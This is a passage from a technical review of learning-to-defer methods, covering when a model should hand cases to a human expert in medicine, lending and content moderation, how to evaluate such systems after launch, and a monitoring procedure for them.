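In Li and colleagues' example, the average outcome is between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it. The ranges overlap by 7 and together cover 13, so the target for deferring is 0.54. The targets for not treating and treating are 0.39 and 0.61. The final policy takes the option with the highest number, so it treats the patient. An older rule, which Li and colleagues attribute to Jesson and others, defers whenever the range for the treatment effect includes zero. That rule would defer to the expert in this example, because the effect could be anywhere from −7 to 13.

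Li and colleagues repeated Gao and Yin's synthetic experiment and reported that their own method had lower regret than nearly all the other learned policies, even when the assumed limit was far from the truth. On IHDP, a benchmark with real features and simulated outcomes, their method had one of the highest average outcomes. It deferred less than a third as often as a method by Ghoummaid and Shalit, which puts each patient's observed outcome directly into the cost of deferring. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the training signal noisy, since patients with the same features can have very different outcomes by chance.

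Without the observed outcomes, however, the targets contain no information about how well the expert performs, so the system may defer to a poor expert or ignore an excellent one.

The overlap measure also fails in lending. The bank knows that a refusal earns exactly zero, so the range for refusing is a single point. Its overlap with any other range has no length, so the target for deferring is always zero. With a limit of 6 on the odds, approving an applicant in Group B would earn between −1.1 and 0.65 on average. The midpoint is below zero, so the method would refuse the whole group and approve Group A, for a total of 240 instead of the team's 320. The method is better suited to choices between two treatments that both have uncertain results.

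### Deferring over a course of treatment

A doctor treating a chronic illness makes a series of decisions, and a poor one may cause harm months later. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares deferring now with letting the model act now and reconsidering whether to defer at the next step.

Suppose a model recommends staying on pills, which is worth 1 today but has a 30% chance of causing drug resistance that would reduce the value by 5 later. The doctor would switch to an injection, which is worth 0.8 today and has a 10% chance of causing the same resistance. A rule based only on today's result would follow the model. Over the whole course, the pills are worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the injection is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so deferring to the doctor is better if using the doctor's time subtracts less than 0.8.

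The method uses past records to estimate how patients' conditions change under each treatment. Because these estimates are uncertain, it draws many plausible versions of them. For each version, it works backwards from the last step to compare deferring now with waiting, taking into account the doctor's time and possible later deferrals. It defers to the doctor if deferring now is better in a large enough share of the versions.

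Joshi and colleagues tested it on a synthetic problem, a diabetes simulator and records of 32,960 HIV patients. Each entry in the table is the total reward over a course of treatment, with the share of steps deferred in brackets.

| | Synthetic | Diabetes | HIV, first study | HIV, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
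| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 6.4 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |
| Madras and colleagues' method | 5.7 (100%) | 35.4 (33%) | 3.3 (40%) | 5.0 (36%) |
| Sequential deferral | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

Sequential deferral had the highest value in every column. In the first HIV study, its lead over the expert was about as large as the margin of error, but it deferred to the expert at only a third of the steps. A version that assumed patients' response to treatment does not change over time did much worse on the synthetic problem and in both HIV studies.

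The "expert" in the diabetes test was a second computer policy, and in the HIV studies it was a treatment policy from medical guidelines or clinical collaborators, so none of the experts were doctors making live decisions. The HIV values are estimates, because no patient followed the combined policy.

The method assumes ignorability at every step. Suppose doctors move patients who keep forgetting their pills to injections, and don't record the reason. The patients who stay on pills are then mostly the ones who take them reliably, so pills look more effective than they would be for everyone. The method would defer too rarely for forgetful patients. Because it values each step using predictions of what follows, the error would also affect earlier decisions.

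## Evaluating a deferral system in operation

A deferral rule learned from old records depends on a forecast of how the model and the expert will perform once they divide the cases. After launch, the organisation can check that forecast against cases the system has decided. The new records also have gaps, because the expert now sees only the cases the rule defers, and the system's decisions determine which cases get labels.

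### What deferral adds to accuracy

Palomba and colleagues treat deferral like a medical treatment and measure its effect on the cases that receive it. In their first scenario, the organisation has the model's prediction for every case, including the deferred ones. A social-media platform can usually arrange this, since running the model on one more post costs almost nothing. Each deferred post then has an answer from the moderator and one from the model, and

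effect of deferral = human accuracy on deferred cases − model accuracy on deferred cases

The gain for the whole system follows directly:

team accuracy − model accuracy = share of cases deferred × effect of deferral

An effect of 0.30 on 10% of cases and an effect of 0.06 on half of the cases both add 3 points to accuracy. Most studies report only the 3 points, which hides the difference in how many human reviews the systems need. With 10,000 posts, the first system gains 300 correct answers from 1,000 reviews, and the second needs 5,000 reviews for the same gain.

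An outside auditor can also work backwards to the effect of deferral from team accuracy, model accuracy and the share of cases deferred alone, even if the company won't release its model's individual predictions.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

In the second scenario, the organisation has no model predictions for deferred cases. Running the model may be expensive, or its owner may refuse to share predictions the system never used. A hospital that hands some of its doctors' cases to a model has the reverse problem. It wants to know how the doctors would have done on those cases, but it has no doctors' decisions for them.

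If the deferral rule compares a score with a threshold, a case just above the threshold should be much like a case just below it, except that a human decided one and the model decided the other. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The evaluator plots accuracy against the score, fits a line to the cases on each side, and extends both lines to the threshold. The gap between the lines at that point estimates the effect of deferral on accuracy for cases at the threshold.

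If the model is right on 78% of cases just below the threshold and the human on 85% just above it, the effect of deferring there is 7 points, and the organisation should defer slightly more. If the effect is negative, it should defer less. At the best threshold the effect is zero, assuming human time is free. The estimate doesn't apply far from the threshold, where the human might be much better or much worse than the model. If two teams of similar moderators use the same model with different thresholds, the evaluator can also estimate the effect for scores between the two thresholds, but this requires a further assumption about how the model's accuracy changes with the score.

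The method assumes continuity. The average accuracy of the model, and that of the human, must not jump at the threshold for any reason other than the change of decision-maker. Nobody can verify this, because the human's answers are missing on one side and the model's on the other, but Palomba and colleagues describe three tests that can reveal a failure:

- Count the cases at each score. A pile-up on one side of the threshold suggests that someone is manipulating the scores, perhaps users who have learned how to word a post so that no moderator sees it.
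- Compare features that existed before the decision, such as a patient's age. They shouldn't jump at the threshold.
- Repeat the analysis at false thresholds, where nothing changes hands. A jump there casts doubt on the real one.

The source of the reference label also has to be the same on both sides of the threshold. If the platform counts the moderator's answer as correct for deferred posts but uses user complaints for the rest, measured human accuracy will jump to 100% at the threshold whatever the moderators do.

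### Results on five datasets

Palomba and colleagues applied both methods to seven deferral systems on one synthetic and four real datasets. They held back 20% of each dataset for testing and varied the share of cases that the model decided. The table gives results for the most accurate of the seven systems on each dataset, which probably inflates the figures slightly.

| Dataset | Share deferred | Effect on deferred cases (points) | Approximate gain in system accuracy (points) |
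|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10% | 41.7 | 4.2 |
| Everyday images | 10% | 26.5 | 2.7 |
| Hate speech | 10% | 29.5 | 3.0 |
| Galaxy images | 10% | 9.6 (not significant) | 1.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 20% | 20.9 | 4.2 |

On the hate-speech data, humans were only 1.9 points more accurate than the model across all posts. On the 10% of posts that the system selected for deferral, they were almost 30 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the deferral score works, and it would be hard to see in team accuracy alone.

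The galaxy result had a p-value of 0.036, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. It was not significant because the researchers were testing 665 hypotheses at once and therefore required a p-value below 0.000075. That is a sensible precaution with so many tests, but a lab with one system and one planned test might have concluded that deferral helped. When the system deferred more than 30% of the images, it did worse than the model alone.

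On the chest X-rays, the effect was significant for men, reaching 26.2 points when the system deferred 20% of images. For women it was positive but smaller, and not significantly different from zero. These data are not enough to support Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. The test set had about 880 X-rays, so roughly 176 were deferred at that setting. Dividing them by sex leaves small groups, and the significance test was very strict. A hospital should treat the result as a reason to collect more X-rays of women, and should test the difference between the two effects directly.

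On the synthetic data, the method gave the expected pattern at the threshold. The model was 35.6 points more accurate than the human there when it decided only 20% of cases, and 48.5 points less accurate when it decided 60%. Between 40% and 50% there was no significant gap, and overall accuracy peaked in the same range. On the real datasets, most gaps were too uncertain to interpret, since only cases near the threshold contribute much. An organisation would need far more data for this method than for the first.

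### When the labels are missing too

Both methods need a correct label for every test case. In the loan example, the team defers the 400 applications in Group B. The officer is right on 75% of them and the model that approves everyone is right on 65%, so deferral raises accuracy in this group by 10 percentage points. Group B makes up 40% of all applications, which gives the team its 4-point lead over the model. But the officer and the model both approve every Group B applicant with a recorded outcome, so the measured effect of deferral is zero.

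The threshold comparison can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose the bank defers by risk score, and applicants on both sides of the threshold resemble Group B. Just below it, the model approves everyone and 65% repay. Just above it, the officer approves half, and 90% of those repay. Among loans with outcomes, accuracy is 25 points higher above the threshold, but the true difference is 10 points.

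The bank can avoid this by comparing earnings, which it knows on both sides of the threshold. They average −$110 per application below it and $20 above it, a gap of $130. The bank still has to assume continuity at the threshold and wait for the loans to mature.

### Whether experts decide as they did before

The people in the four real datasets gave their answers without any deferral system. In the galaxy data, for example, the "expert" is one of 30 annotators, drawn at random for each image. An expert working in a deferral system sees harder cases, may know that the model has passed them on, and may have a queue waiting. Any of these could change the expert's accuracy.

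Palomba and colleagues discuss two experiments on how telling people about a deferral affects their decisions. Bondi and others (2022) studied people who checked wildlife-camera photographs for animals. Telling them that the model had deferred a photo improved their accuracy on photos the model would have got right. It had no statistically significant effect on photos the model would have got wrong, where human judgement is most needed. Hemmer and others (2023) ran an image-classification study with a system that took account of where humans outperform the model. Results improved even though nobody told the participants about the deferral. The two studies don't settle how much the message matters, because the system in the first didn't take account of who was better at what. They do suggest that an organisation should treat the wording of a deferral notice as part of the system, and evaluate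 the system again when the wording changes.

Two studies of real court decisions provide some evidence. In the Dane County trial, seeing the algorithm's recommendation changed some decisions. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, one violent offence by a released defendant made the less skilled judges stricter in other cases. Neither study involved deferral, but a deferral rule also changes what experts know about the model and which cases they have seen recently.

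A change in case mix could be expensive for the bank in a way that no calculation from the old records would reveal. The officer used to refuse 26% of all applications, including half of Group B. Suppose that, after several months of seeing only Group B, the officer drifts back to refusing 26% of whatever arrives, but is as good as before at picking whom to refuse. Accuracy in Group B then falls from 75% to about 70%. The team is still more accurate than the model, at 82.1%, but its earnings fall from $32,000 to about $7,000, below the $29,600 the officer earned alone.

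The effect of deferral is therefore also a margin of safety. If the effect measured in the records is 30 points, human accuracy on deferred cases can fall by almost 30 points before the system does worse than the model alone. In Group B the margin is 10 points. An effect as small as the one on galaxy images could disappear if the annotators became less accurate out of boredom.

Palomba and colleagues warn that continuity could fail if experts try harder on deferred cases than they otherwise would. If they try equally hard on all deferred cases, the comparison at the threshold still measures what the running system achieves, but a hospital couldn't use it to predict how its doctors would do if they went back to reading every scan.

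### Labels that arrive only for deferred cases

Once a system is running, its developers usually want to update it with new labels. On many platforms those labels come from human reviewers, so they exist only for deferred cases. Suppose a platform automates 9,000 posts a week and defers 1,000. A new kind of coded abuse appears in 200 posts a week, and the model passes all of them with high confidence. Its accuracy on automated posts falls by more than 2 percentage points, but every figure computed from reviewed posts stays the same.

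This kind of feedback also makes some mistakes permanent. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a certain type of question, and the system should defer whenever accuracy is below 70%. The system estimates the model's accuracy from five reviewed questions. About one time in three, the model will be right on at least four of them. The estimate is then 80% or more, so the system stops deferring and receives no further labels that could correct it. An estimate that is too low does much less damage, because the system keeps deferring and the new labels correct the estimate.

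*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for this situation. A language model answers each question several times, and the level of agreement among its answers serves as a confidence score. The system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of agreement. It sees the correct answer only when it defers, and then only after the question has waited in the expert's queue.

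Their rule, called KL-PBD, acts on the lowest accuracy that the labels still make plausible. With n labels at a given level and an observed accuracy ĥ, this is the smallest q for which

n × [ ĥ · log(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) · log((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ log T + log(log T)

where T is the total number of questions. The bracket measures how badly an accuracy of q would fit the observed labels. If T is 100,000 and the observed accuracy is 80%, the lowest plausible value is 2% after 5 labels, 55% after 100 and 68% after 400. With a fixed threshold of 70%, the system would need about 540 labels before it trusted the model on that type of question. This caution prevents the permanent mistake, but it uses a lot of expert time.

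The rule also takes the queue into account. It defers if

cost of a wrong answer × (1 − plausible accuracy) > cost of a review + extra waiting it will cause

The right-hand side grows with the queue, so the system accepts less reliable answers when the expert is busy. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert finished a question in 35% of rounds. Even with an empty queue, an ideal system would defer only if the model's accuracy was below about 69%.

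Saketos and colleagues measure regret, the extra cost compared with a system that knew the model's accuracy at each level from the start. They prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of T if those accuracies are clearly above or below the thresholds. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of T times the number of levels. They prove that no method can do much better in general. The table shows regret after 100,000 questions for the language model Qwen3-4B.

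| Method | School maths | Harder maths | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD with less caution | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Uses the observed accuracy as it stands | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Takes the model's confidence at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learns cautiously but ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Each wrong answer has a loss of 1, so on the medical questions the method that relies on early estimates added as much loss as 2,237 more wrong answers would. The model's confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy on these questions, since it was wrong 21% of the time even when all 20 of its answers agreed. Confidence was more informative on the harder maths questions, where treating the score as accurate worked better than the standard version of KL-PBD.

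Workload can change team accuracy even if it has no effect on the expert. In a separate simulation with a different set of costs, the same system answered 77% of questions correctly when the expert finished a question in 20% of rounds, and 99% when the expert finished one in every round. The difference came entirely from how often the system could defer. Accuracy measured in a quiet month may therefore be a poor forecast of accuracy in a busy one.

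The experiments had no human participants and assumed that experts are always right. In practice, the label for a deferred case is often the expert's own answer, so the organisation can use it to monitor the model but not the expert.

### Experts who change over time

Experts go off shift, leave, or stop keeping up with a subject. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the pool of available experts differ from one case to the next. The system scores each possible label and each expert, and usually picks the available option with the highest score. With a small probability it picks an option at random, so that it keeps learning about the lower-scoring ones. Under the standard schedule, this probability is 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth.

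Under technical conditions on the scoring method, the total excess loss compared with the best fixed rule provably grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. Eight times as many cases would therefore halve the guaranteed limit on the average excess loss per case. If one option is almost certainly the best for every case, the limit on the total improves to about the square root of T, and four times as many cases are enough to halve the limit on the average.

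In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four topics with help from three simulated experts. Each expert began with perfect knowledge of two topics and guessed on the others, then gradually switched specialisms. The system kept choosing experts who were usually right, and its accuracy rose during the switch. In a smaller experiment with human image labels, the method did better than a baseline that relied on confidence.

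These results don't solve the problem of labels that arrive only for deferred cases. Dang and colleagues assume that the system always learns whether its action was correct, even when it answered by itself. A platform that never reviews its automated decisions doesn't have this information. The guarantee is also relative to a single fixed rule, which may be a low standard when experts change a lot. The random choices include labels as well as experts. A hospital could randomise which qualified doctor sees a case, but it couldn't accept occasional random diagnoses.

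### Retraining on the cases the system accepted

In lending, the pattern is reversed, and labels come from the cases the system approves. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows that repeated retraining can go badly wrong even if the applicants never change. In its example, every applicant has the good outcome, and 90% are of one type and 10% of the other. The model can only score the two types in opposite directions or treat them equally. If the lender saw every applicant's label, retraining would lead the model to treat the types equally and accept everyone. But if the first model accepts only the smaller type, every label the lender sees is good, so retraining makes the model as confident as it can be, and it continues to refuse the other 90% of applicants, even though they are good too.

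To correct for this, the paper includes refused applicants in the training data, each with a range of possible repayment rates, and trains against a near-worst case within that range. The range comes from the most similar applicants whom any earlier model accepted. Suppose the chance of repayment can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between two applicants' records. If accepted applicants 0.4 units away from a refused applicant repay 70% of the time, the refused applicant's chance of repayment is between 64% and 76%. The ranges narrow as successive models accept different people.

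The paper proves that if retraining with complete labels would converge to a stable model, the robust version stays within a limited distance of that model. The limit is smaller when the ranges are narrower and a smaller share of applicants is refused. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robust version converges. In simulated lending with 400 rounds of retraining, the average width of the ranges fell to 0.08, and the method came closer to the stable model than any alternative without full labels. A doubly robust estimator diverged, possibly because a fixed approval threshold leaves no overlap between approved and refused applicants.

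The limit on how fast repayment can change, 15 points per unit here, can't be learned from accepted applicants alone. Setting it 50% too high or too low made little difference to the loss in the simulation. The researchers also tried estimating it from a small number of randomly accepted applicants.

No human takes part in this system. The model accepts people by their recorded features, so accepted applicants are a fair guide to others with the same features. In a deferral system, this no longer holds if an officer uses an unrecorded cue. In the loan example, retraining on the team's approved loans therefore leads the bank to approve everyone, the same money-losing rule it would get from training on the officer's old records. The bank can detect this mistake because it now has outcomes for all of Group B and will eventually see that 35% default. If retraining had instead led it to refuse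 the whole group, it would have had no later loans from that group to reveal a mistake.

### A monitoring procedure

An organisation can protect itself from most of these problems if it decides what to record and test before launch:

1. For every case, store the model's prediction, the deferral score, the threshold, the version of the system, the expert's identity, the length of the queue and what the expert knew about the deferral. Run the model on deferred cases too, but don't show the expert the result unless the system is meant to.
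2. Send a small random share of automated cases to an expert, mixed in with the deferred ones and unmarked, and record the probability of selection. If 300 of these cases contain no model errors, the error rate on automated cases is probably below 1%. Where a refusal hides the outcome, a second opinion isn't enough, and the organisation needs random audits that reverse some refusals.
3. Get reference labels from someone other than the expert who decided the case. Insert some old cases with known outcomes to check whether experts are changing.
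4. Each month, calculate the effect of deferral with its margin of error. Suppose the expert and the model disagree on 40 of 100 deferred cases, and the expert is right on 30 of those. The effect is 20 points, plus or minus 12. Report it separately for important groups of cases and for busy and quiet periods.
5. Compare cases on either side of the threshold if there are enough of them, after running the three tests of continuity. Use the result to move the threshold in small steps.
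6. Before retraining, list which decisions produced the new labels. Keep the old version running in the background, and compare the two on the randomly selected cases, not on those that either version chose.
7. Agree in advance what result will trigger a return to the previous system. Twelve monthly checks on four groups make 48 tests, of which two or three would fall below the usual 5% limit by chance. A limit of about 0.1% for each test avoids most false alarms, but it also delays the detection of real problems, so a hospital may prefer to investigate earlier and accept more false alarms than a platform would.
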